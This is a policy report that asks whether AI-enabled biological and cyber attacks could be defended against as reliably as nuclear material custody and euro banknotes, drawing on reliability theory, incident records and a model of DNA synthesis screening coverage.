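# Whether AI-enabled biological and cyber threats can be defended against as reliably as nuclear theft and counterfeiting

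## What makes a threat possible to defend against almost perfectly?

A defensible domain is a field in which defenders can stop nearly all serious attacks over a long period. Few fields qualify, and the standard candidates are guarding nuclear weapons and protecting banknotes from counterfeiting. Most other security, from shop doors to email filters, aims only to keep losses bearable. As AI systems become able to help with biological attacks and cyberattacks, it matters more whether defenders could stop nearly all of those too.

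Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds from a written sequence, without a sample from a living thing. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and a patch is a software change that removes it. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. In this report, an attack is AI-enabled when AI reduces the skill, time or money it needs.

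AI developers use much the same units to decide which abilities would be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for cyberattacks, which includes a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of finding new vulnerabilities. The threshold also includes giving an attacker with a talented undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing power a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

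### Six conditions

Six conditions seem to make near-perfect defence possible. Each comes with a rough test.

1. A chokepoint: must nearly every attack pass through a step that defenders can control?
2. Cheap and accurate verification: can defenders tell a dangerous object, order, customer or program from a harmless one, at a price they will pay every time?
3. Few targets, or targets whose design the defender controls: can the defender guard every target, or else rebuild them so that the attack stops working?
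4. Few attempts: are serious attempts rare enough that a realistic defence could stop them all?
5. Failures that are small, visible and reversible: if one attack gets through, can the defender notice it and undo the damage?
6. A defender who adapts faster than the attacker: when a new method of attack appears, does the remedy spread before the method does?

The list draws on the literature on arms control, safety engineering, computer security and recent AI policy. Nobody has shown that a defender needs all six, or that six are enough. Strength in one can also make up for weakness in another. For example, a very good chokepoint can make up for a large number of attempts, and a field where failures do little harm can tolerate a chokepoint that some attempts get past.

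The idea of a chokepoint comes mostly from arms control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The essay stresses that these efforts still required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. A chokepoint is also of little use without the second condition, the ability to tell good traffic from bad, because defenders who lack it must either let everything through or block everything.

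Game theory suggests that a defender with a large advantage against every type of attack can still be in a poor position overall if there are many types. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) models a defender who divides resources among several types of attack and loses if the defence falls short against any one of them. For each type, the model divides the attacker's resources by the effective level of defence, and α is the sum of these ratios. By dividing resources in the best way, the defender can guarantee a probability of success of at least 1 − α/2 when α is no more than 1, and at least 1/(2α) when it is larger. If the defence outweighs the attack ten to one against a single type, α is 0.1 and the guarantee is 95%. With the same advantage against each of ten types, α is 1 and the guarantee drops to 50%, and with twenty types it is 25%. These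 are lower bounds, so a defender may do better.

The sixth condition comes mainly from people who doubt that controls on AI can hold for long. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want societies to also work on reducing the harm a given capability causes once it has spread to a given degree. The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar case for using "adaptation buffers" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Helen Toner* defines these buffers as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability.

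A buffer helps defenders only if they use it better than attackers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance, and gives the example of tools that detect vulnerabilities, which may help either side.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a defence stops each of N independent attempts with probability r, it stops all of them with probability r^N.

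| Chance of stopping each attempt (r) | All of 10 stopped | All of 100 stopped | All of 10,000 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 attempts. Cutting the miss rate a hundredfold, so that the defence stops 99.99% of attempts, raises that chance to 99%. If the number of attempts also rises a hundredfold, to 10,000, the chance falls back to 37%. As a rule of thumb, a defence that misses one attempt in N has a 37% chance of stopping all of N attempts, and a 99% chance requires a miss rate about a hundred times lower.

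AI could undo a defence by making attacks easy enough for many more people to attempt, even if no single attack became more sophisticated. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to expertise and tacit knowledge (practical know-how gained in the lab) as historical barriers to biological attack that AI may erode. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the extreme case, in which do-it-yourself biology tools let anybody with basic training kill millions.

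In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) modelled a world of that kind using one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is across its population and another for the population's psychology and social conditions. Even with optimistic values for the second parameter, the model gives human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. After 80 times the median, only one civilisation in 10^24 remains. This is r^N again, with r equal to one-half and N equal to 80. The model's weakest assumption is that the danger stays constant over time, with no defender who learns. The result is better read as an account of what happens when the fourth and sixth conditions both fail than as a forecast.

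Whether a low r^N means disaster depends on the fifth condition. A defender that is 99.99% reliable should expect about one failure in 10,000 attempts, which would be an excellent result for a bank facing forged cheques but not for a city facing epidemics.

Real attempts to beat a defence seldom succeed or fail independently. A defence might, for example, have a 1% chance of containing a hole that every attacker would find, and otherwise stop everything. It would then have a 99% chance of stopping every attempt, whether ten people try or ten million, and a 1% chance of stopping none. Identical copies of a program come close to this pattern, since they all share any vulnerability. If few capable attackers have yet looked for a hole in such a defence, a long period without a breach is weak evidence that it is strong.

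Defenders usually try to raise r by stacking several defences, so that an attack that gets past one may be stopped by another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the effect for techniques meant to keep AI systems safe, and the same reasoning applies here. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that their failures are independent and that harm requires all ten to fail together. If the ten always fail on the same occasions, the risk is still 10%, the same as with one.

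In most real defenses, the layers are only partly independent. If they share even one cause of failure, such as a common database or a dishonest supervisor, their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If that shared cause disables every layer 1% of the time, the total risk cannot fall below 1%, however many layers the defender adds. The layers must also be arranged so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. Ten locks on one door meet this condition, but a building with ten doors and one lock on each is less secure than a building with a single locked door, because the intruder needs to open only one. Defenders therefore want a chokepoint, a single place that every attacker has to pass through.

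### Accidents and adversaries

Some organisations seem to run hazardous operations for years with hardly a disaster, and researchers have studied how they do it. Karlene Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* traces this research to the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts counted an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. A clean record over 10,000 independent occasions suggests a miss rate, as used in the table above, of at most a few in 10,000.

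Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini set out the optimistic case in 1991, with evidence from two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. Their school of thought attributes such reliability to leaders who agree on both safety and performance as goals, a culture of reliability that combines central and local decisions, systematic learning from near misses, and plenty of backup people and equipment.

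The older, pessimistic case comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters others, which leaves operators little time to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. He added that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident because they add complexity. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) extended the challenge to nuclear weapons, using formerly classified material to question the optimism their safety record had inspired.

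Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) concluded that the two schools had been arguing about different things. Three of these engineers, Dulac, Marais and Leveson, then criticised both schools in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They argue that Roberts's test is too generous, because one can imagine most hazardous activities failing every second of the day, and that the organisations La Porte and Consolini studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. They also argue that Perrow was wrong to treat redundancy as the only engineering remedy. They accept that redundancy can itself cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the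 Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also replace a hazardous material, loosen the coupling or simplify the system.

Dulac and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, and it supports the third and fifth conditions. Much of what looks like organisational excellence comes from working on a problem that somebody has already made manageable. This is encouraging mainly where defenders control the design.

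Most of this work concerns accidents, however, which are not aimed at a system's weak points as attacks are. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes a program that must survive random faults ("Murphy's computer") from one that must survive an intelligent enemy who makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time ("Satan's computer"). The second term comes from Anderson and Needham. Their paper *Programming Satan's Computer* examines the short exchanges computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. These protocols may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely found errors in well-known ones years after publication, because a hostile party could alter the messages at will.

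The value of r depends on whether attackers can choose how to attack. Suppose a system has ten ways in, and its defence blocks 99.9% of attempts through nine of them and half of attempts through the tenth. It stops about 95% of attempts spread randomly across the ten, but only 50% of those by an attacker who has studied the system and uses the weakest. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticised the American government's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism for treating terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much harm an attack would do. The committee recommended models in which attackers observe the defences and then choose. Attackers' ability to choose can also help the defender, because those who see a strong defence may give up or go elsewhere, so N partly depends on r.

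An attacker has to get everything right when every route runs through one controlled step, or when the defender can catch an intruder after entry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats a common complaint in computer security, that attackers need a single weakness while defenders must build a perfectly secure system. This applies only when the defender has many entrances to protect and can't stop an intruder who gets in.

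Guarding nuclear sites raises both the problem of redundancy and the problem of adversaries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American experts called for more guards, but Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra forces could reduce security. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, but each additional guard makes the others slacken and lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six achieves nothing. Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. If each one instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.95, the force soon approaches 100%. No public data showed which model was right. A larger force can also reduce the danger from the shared failure Sagan feared, a traitor among the guards. Against three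 attackers, one traitor is a serious problem in a force of five but much less so in a force of twenty.

Bunn objected more fundamentally to quoting any percentage without saying who is attacking. A force that reliably beats three trained attackers may have little chance against ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, and test sites with mock assaults. Every value of r above also depends on who is attacking. AI that cuts the skill, time or money an attack needs can increase the number of attempts and make each attacker more capable than the one the defence was built to stop.

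## Why do nuclear custody and banknotes hold up so well?

A terrorist group could get a nuclear weapon from a government, steal one, or steal the material to build a crude one. That material is either highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) or plutonium chemically separated from used reactor fuel. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), no non-state group could build and run the plants that make these materials, but a group that already had highly enriched uranium might be able to build a crude weapon. Preventing a group from building its own bomb therefore depends mainly on guarding the material.

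### Scarce material at known sites

The material for nuclear bombs is scarce in the sense that very few organisations can make more of it, and they keep what they have at guarded sites. The stocks themselves are large. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The National Academies' estimates for 2022 were similar, at about 1,250 and 550 tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb.

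Outsiders can only roughly estimate the world's stock of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. The 2022 estimate for uranium has a margin of error of about 125 tonnes either way, enough for 5,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. The margin is no sign that anything is missing, but it means only the owners could notice a theft from the totals. International safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping that check whether a country is diverting material into weapons. By IPFM's figures, about 8 tonnes of the uranium and 165 tonnes of the plutonium are under safeguards or other international monitoring, together less than a tenth of the total stock. The rest is also guarded, but its owners check their own records. Joan Rohlfing, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wrote that no worldwide system tracked or secured all weapons-usable material.

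Nuclear material is easier to guard because it is kept at few sites. The National Academies found that 22 countries hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, while 32 countries and Taiwan have given up all of theirs. About 85 facilities still use highly enriched uranium, 56 of them in Russia. With so few sites, a government can afford to spend heavily on each one. Y-12, a uranium complex in Tennessee, planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012.

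Removing all the nuclear material from a site and closing it is better still, because the site no longer needs guards, but this work has slowed. Countries declared holding about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). In 2025 the United States stopped diluting its surplus plutonium for disposal, and Russia formally left an agreement requiring both countries to dispose of plutonium from weapons.

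Warheads are easier to keep track of than nuclear material. A warhead is a single object with a serial number, whereas a plant that processes powders and solutions has to measure what it holds and accept some error. Many American warheads also carry permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise* reported that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them deployed. SIPRI warns that nuclear-armed states are becoming less open about their arsenals, so these figures are estimates.

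Defenders have a much harder job once material has left a site, because weapons-usable uranium and plutonium are compact and only weakly radioactive, and borders are long and busy. The Belfer Center's 2019 report *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty* calls it very challenging to stop a crude bomb from entering a country. Police can still recover stolen material before anyone builds a bomb with it, and have done so several times. But a nuclear explosion in a city is neither small nor reversible, so custody fails the fifth condition and has to make up for that by stopping thefts early.

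Defenders have not been especially quick to adapt, either. The National Academies cite a 2023 survey of 46 countries and Taiwan, all with nuclear facilities. Regulations in 17 of the 47 did not require a regularly updated design basis threat, and those in 31 did not require the full set of drug tests, background checks and fitness checks for staff. Custody has probably survived these gaps because the material is still so hard to make. The Belfer Center expects drones and cyberattacks to make thieves more capable, which would test security at the sites more severely.

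### Three very different records

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) puts the total at 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359, nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Another 3,147 probably had no such connection, and the intent in the remaining 1,120 was unclear, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Reporting is voluntary, so the total is too low by an unknown amount. The 359 include frauds in which the seller had no radioactive material.

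Most of these incidents involved radioactive sources of the kind that hospitals and factories use, which can injure people but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind, a category that includes ordinary uranium and thorium.

Custody of these ordinary sources is far from perfect. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, almost 55% of them in transit. That is about 400 in 33 years, or twelve a year. With roughly 20 million shipments a year, the reported rate is below one per million shipments. Few of those shipments attracted a thief, so this rate is a poor measure of how well the defence works when somebody tries. The material is still missing in more than 59% of the thefts in transit. The authorities usually recover the most dangerous sources,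 according to the IAEA (2019).

Of the 3,497 incidents in the IAEA's database at the end of 2018, about 1% involved weapons-usable material. Highly enriched uranium accounted for 33 and plutonium for four, excluding smoke detectors and other small plutonium devices. Just over half of these 37 incidents probably had no criminal purpose. Contaminated scrap metal was one recurring cause. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms were in 1994.

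This record is good but not perfect. Whenever stolen uranium is seized, security had already failed once, because someone got it out of a building. In some cases the seized grams appeared to be samples from a larger stock that nobody had secured. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded, so a fall in seizures could mean fewer thefts or just fewer arrests. The Belfer Center knew of no seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 2011 and early 2019, but it found little in the public information about earlier cases to suggest that the security gaps had been closed. The database cannot confirm that thefts fell, but they probably did, because security at nuclear sites improved a great deal after the early 1990s.

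In recent years, countries have also reported few incidents with a probable link to trafficking or malicious use: six in 2023, according to BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024), and three in 2024, according to the IAEA (2025). Most traffickers are opportunists with little money or skill, so the database contains few cases that test custody against a capable thief.

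Warheads have the cleanest record of the three. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a complete one.

### Minot and Y-12

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber took off from Minot, an Air Force base in North Dakota, and carried six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads to the Barksdale base in Louisiana. The crews at Minot thought the missiles were unarmed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated, and its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff had swapped one rack of missiles for another, but the papers that crews used for their daily work still listed the original rack. The crew that opened the store should have checked every missile, and three other groups should have checked again before take-off, but none of the four did so properly.

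The four checks shared causes of failure, so they were not independent. Everybody believed that the missiles carried no warheads, and the Defense Science Board later found that some crews did not think the instruction to "verify" the payload required a physical check. The base had also dropped a rule requiring each crew to sign for weapons by serial number when it took them over. A crew at Barksdale finally followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then, the warheads had gone unnoticed for 36 hours, according to a Washington Post account quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability*.

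The warheads never left the Air Force's hands, so the failure at Minot was in counting them rather than guarding them. It still matters, because a thief benefits while the owner does not know what is missing. The Center for Public Integrity describes a separate lapse involving weapon components in late 2006, which the Pentagon did not discover until March 2008.

The Defense Science Board saw the Minot incident as part of a longer decline. Official panels had warned for at least a decade that attention to nuclear weapons had slipped since the end of the Cold War, but the warnings had little lasting effect. A low number of attacks gives the defender fewer chances to fail, but it may also weaken the defense, because people who check thousands of missiles and never find anything wrong have less and less reason to look carefully.

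Guarding failed at Y-12 on July 28, 2012, when three trespassers, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the outside of the building that stores highly enriched uranium before any guard saw them. They did not get inside. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures that night in equipment, alarm response and supervision.

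Before the intrusion, senior officials had considered Y-12 one of the better-performing sites in the American weapons complex. Their ratings drew on reports based on the contractors' self-assessments, and the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that officials had known about a growing backlog of broken security equipment. The intrusion by three amateurs showed that officials had badly overestimated the reliability of at least part of the defence. However, the trespassers did not test the building's walls, which were a further layer of protection, and a thief would also have had to escape.

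### Banknotes

Concentration cannot be what protects euro notes, which lack nearly everything that protects warheads. Hundreds of millions of people carry them, anyone can try to print one, and attempts never stop. At the end of April 2026, 31.3 billion euro notes worth €1.6 trillion were in circulation, according to *Making cash fit for the future*, by Henk Esselink of the European Central Bank (2026).

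The authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeit euro notes from circulation in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine ones, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). About 80% were €20 or €50 notes. The average fake had a face value of about €51, so the year's total was a little under €23 million. The person left holding a fake loses its face value, and there is usually no further harm.

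Euro counterfeiting peaked at 64 counterfeits per million notes in 2009 and fell to a low of 12 in 2021, according to Astrid Mitchell's *Low Levels of Euro Counterfeiting for 2022*. The ECB counted 860,000 counterfeits in 2009, and the annual total reached a then-record high in 2015, as DW's *Record amount of fake euros flood market* (2016) reported.

| Year | Counterfeits withdrawn | Per million genuine notes |
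|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 860,000 | 64 |
| 2015 | 899,000 | about 50 |
| 2021 | about 347,000 | 12 |
| 2022 | 376,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 444,000 | 14 |

More than half of the fall from 64 to 14 counterfeits per million comes from growth in the number of genuine notes. Between 2009 and 2025, the number of counterfeits roughly halved, while the number of genuine notes grew from about 12.8 billion to about 31 billion. Many of the extra notes are in savings or abroad, so they don't give forgers more opportunities to pass fakes in European shops. Among notes that change hands every day, the proportion of fakes is probably higher than 14 per million. Still, halving the number of fakes while scanners and printers kept improving is an achievement.

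Anyone can check a banknote in a few seconds by feeling the paper and the raised print, looking at the watermark and tilting the note to see the hologram change. Most counterfeits would fail this check, since the ECB says they have no security features or only very poor imitations. Shops, banks and cash carriers also use machines to check notes, and the euro area's central banks test whether these machines can reliably recognise fakes.

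The most important check comes later, when notes return to the banking system. A shop deposits its takings, machines at the bank or the cash carrier examine the notes, and central banks sort many of them again. Banks and cash carriers found more than 85% of the counterfeits detected in 2025, according to Esselink. Most of those fakes had probably fooled at least one person already. Banknotes are therefore a defensible domain only in a loose sense. Forgers often pass a single note, but they rarely keep large numbers of fakes in circulation, because a note in regular use soon reaches a machine.

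If a machine caught 90% of fakes on each trip through a bank, and its errors were independent, one fake in a thousand would survive three trips. But a forgery good enough to fool one machine would probably fool every machine of the same type, so extra trips would add little protection. Issuers address that risk by changing the machines or the notes.

A banknote issuer decides what every genuine note looks like, so it can add features that existing forgeries lack. Few defenders have this advantage. Mitchell reports that the counterfeit rate fell particularly from 2015 onwards, with the introduction of the second series of euro notes. The timing suggests that the new designs helped, although the growth in genuine notes and the decline of cash in shops make the size of the effect hard to judge. But redesign is slow. The ECB's Governing Council is due to choose the look of a third series at the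 end of 2026, and technical work on its security features can start only after that. Older notes stay valid in the meantime, so forgers can still copy an old design.

Central banks have also created a partial chokepoint in the tools that counterfeiters use. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of leading economies, authorised work on a way to deter people from counterfeiting with personal computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which has 36 member central banks and note-printing authorities, then developed technology that keeps computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note. Companies take part voluntarily. According to *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), a draft that the companies had agreed on, they included every major inkjet printer maker in the world.

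Voluntary cooperation probably works here because a few large companies make most printers, and hardly any customer has a legitimate reason to reproduce a banknote. The system only needs to discourage people who would otherwise try forging notes on a home printer, not stop professional forgers. This leaves shops and banks with fewer attempts to deal with. It is hard to say how many forgeries the system has prevented, because nobody can count the people who gave up.

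### How much a good record proves

Counterfeit statistics include only detected fakes, so they omit forged notes left in a drawer and forgeries good enough that no machine rejects them. Even if the authorities found only one fake in ten, the true rate would be 140 per million, or one note in about 7,000. For fakes to make up 1% of all notes, there would have to be about 700 for every one that the authorities withdraw in a year. A hidden stock of that size is unlikely, at least among the notes people spend, because those notes keep returning to banks.

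The owner of a stolen warhead would probably notice the theft, though, judging by the Minot incident, that might take a day or two. But very few people have seriously tried to steal one, so the lack of successful thefts is weak evidence that custody is secure.

If a defence has stopped all n attempts against it, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. That p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

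A defence that has stopped all of 100 attempts might still let through up to 3% of attackers, and after only ten attempts the figure is 26%. Showing that a defence stops 99.99% of attempts would take about 30,000 failed attempts in a row.

For warheads, the number of attempted thefts, n, is small, and nobody outside the governments concerned knows what it is. A day on which nobody tries to steal a warhead is no evidence of how the guards would respond to an attempt, so we can't get a larger n by counting every warhead on every day as a chance for theft. Doing so would repeat the mistake that Dulac and colleagues found in Roberts's test for reliable organisations.

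Counting years gives an estimate of the yearly risk of theft without requiring the number of attempts, but it doesn't measure how likely each attempt is to succeed. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without a publicly confirmed theft. If the risk had been the same every year, the same reasoning would put it below 3/81, or 3.7% a year. That still allows one theft every 27 years on average. The bound also depends on both how strong the guards are and how rare thieves are, so it would no longer hold if more people tried or if they were better equipped.

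The case for trusting warhead custody has to rest mainly on other evidence: how hard the material is to make, how few sites there are, and how guards perform in mock attacks. Even this evidence can mislead if it covers only part of the defence. Two months before the break-in at Y-12, a federal assessment concluded that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders.

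## Is DNA synthesis a chokepoint for biological weapons?

Governments can guard the material for nuclear bombs because it is so hard to make. No biological material is as scarce, since living things copy their own DNA. The closest equivalent is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online from commercial suppliers. In synthesis screening, a supplier checks customers and their orders for synthetic DNA or RNA (a close chemical relative of DNA that carries the genes of many viruses) before making or shipping anything. The supplier looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If an order contains one, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

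Synthesis would be a chokepoint if nearly every biological attack needed synthetic DNA and governments could control everyone who sells it.

### The supply-chain case

The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the fullest recent case that DNA synthesis is a chokepoint. The institute is an American think tank, but the essay was written by staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, including some of the projects the essay recommends. They spent several months with outside researchers assessing more than 200 other possible points of intervention against a biological attack, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets (ventilated enclosures for handling microbes), and none looked as promising as synthetic DNA.

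Part of their reasoning is that almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic uses synthetic DNA early on, whereas many other supplies matter only for a narrow class of pathogens. DNA orders also reveal more than orders for other supplies. A company that sells pipettes can find out who its customer is, but a company that sells DNA can also see whether the customer wants part of the smallpox virus or the gene for a fluorescent protein. Finally, making long pieces of DNA with the very low error rates that demanding customers need takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell DNA at the length of a whole gene. By IFP's count, 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

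It is encouraging that there are only 200 DNA suppliers, because inspectors could visit every one. That is not vastly more than the roughly 85 facilities that still use highly enriched uranium. But nuclear sites are meant to keep their material inside, whereas DNA suppliers ship their product to customers they have mostly never met. Someone has to decide whether to fill each order, so the accuracy and cost of the checks matter much more than they do at a nuclear site.

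The number of suppliers also grows if one counts companies that make only shorter pieces. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 700 known suppliers. Only 69 of those, about one in ten, have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. The share that screen is probably higher, because a company may screen without advertising it, but it is hard to say by how much.

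IFP's claim about necessity covers only the engineering of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, not every biological weapon. IFP describes live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint and wants stronger controls on the collections that hold them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that rules about synthetic DNA leave open other ways of making a dangerous pathogen, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*. A government with its own weapons programme would not need a commercial DNA supplier.

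Synthetic DNA seems to be a chokepoint mainly for individuals and groups outside government trying to make engineered pathogens. It would still be well worth controlling, since a disease that spreads from person to person can do far more harm than one that doesn't.

### Is partial coverage worth having?

Suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for nearly two decades, and some formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to agree on common safeguards. Others have stayed out, mostly for economic reasons. A company that screens pays for the checks and sometimes annoys customers, while nearly all of the benefit goes to the public. Zakaria and colleagues describe a free-rider problem, in which companies that screen little or not at all can offer lower prices and faster delivery than those that screen properly. The danger may also seem remote, because nobody is known to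 have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Researchers who tested suppliers with trial orders have concluded that screening across the industry is still inadequate.

IFP therefore wants governments to make screening compulsory, and sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory) should screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern. Legitimate researchers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. The last target is what IFP calls strategic ambiguity, meaning that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

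One objection is that 80% is not enough, because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Zakaria and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the "least stringent combination available" determines how much protection there is. But they don't dismiss partial screening, because they think deterrence grows disproportionately as more suppliers take part. They treat screening as one imperfect layer among several, along with export controls and oversight by universities and companies of their own laboratories.

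IFP replies that this objection addresses only denial, meaning whether a supplier refuses the order, and that deterrence and monitoring matter at least as much. A buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen must either risk an investigation with every order or not order at all. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and IFP reports that car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it.

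The comparison shows that uncertainty can deter people, but it is weaker evidence than IFP takes it to be. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so an arrest after one theft prevents many later ones, and a city that still loses thousands of cars a year can count the scheme as a success. With a pandemic pathogen, the first successful attack could be a disaster. Somebody set on mass murder may also be harder to deter than a thief, who can look for easier money elsewhere if stealing cars becomes too risky. And IFP's own modelling gives a very different result from LoJack at low coverage, since raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers makes hardly any difference.

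### A model of repeated orders

IFP developed that model in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing biological misuse for more than 25 years. It is a Markov chain, a set of stages in which the chance of moving to any other stage depends only on the current one. A would-be attacker may give up before ordering anything, or the police may intervene first. Otherwise, the attacker chooses a supplier. The attacker gets the DNA if the supplier doesn't screen orders, whether the attacker knew that or got lucky, or if the supplier screens but misses the order. A supplier that catches the order may report the attacker. An attacker who is still free and willing then tries again.

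In this model, patchy screening provides almost no protection. Protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%, and IFP concludes that 70–80% coverage would meaningfully reduce the risk. IFP calls 80% a target rather than a threshold, and says 75% would be much better than 30%.

A much simpler version of the model shows where this pattern comes from. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let c be coverage and e be effectiveness, the share of dangerous orders that a screening supplier catches. Let q be the probability that a blocked buyer is caught or gives up. If the buyer picks suppliers at random, each order has a probability ce of being blocked and 1 − ce of going through. After a block, the buyer tries again with probability 1 − q and is then back at the start. The probability of eventual success, S, must therefore satisfy

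S = (1 − ce) + ce(1 − q)S

and solving for S gives

S = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − q)).

IFP's targets correspond only roughly to c = 0.8 and e = 0.9, because IFP's 90% is the share of suppliers that pass a test, while e is the share of orders that a supplier catches. If half of all blocked buyers are caught or give up (q = 0.5), the formula gives 0.28/0.64, or 44%.

| Coverage (c) | Effectiveness (e) | One order gets through | Buyer eventually succeeds (q = 0.5) |
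|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 32% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% |

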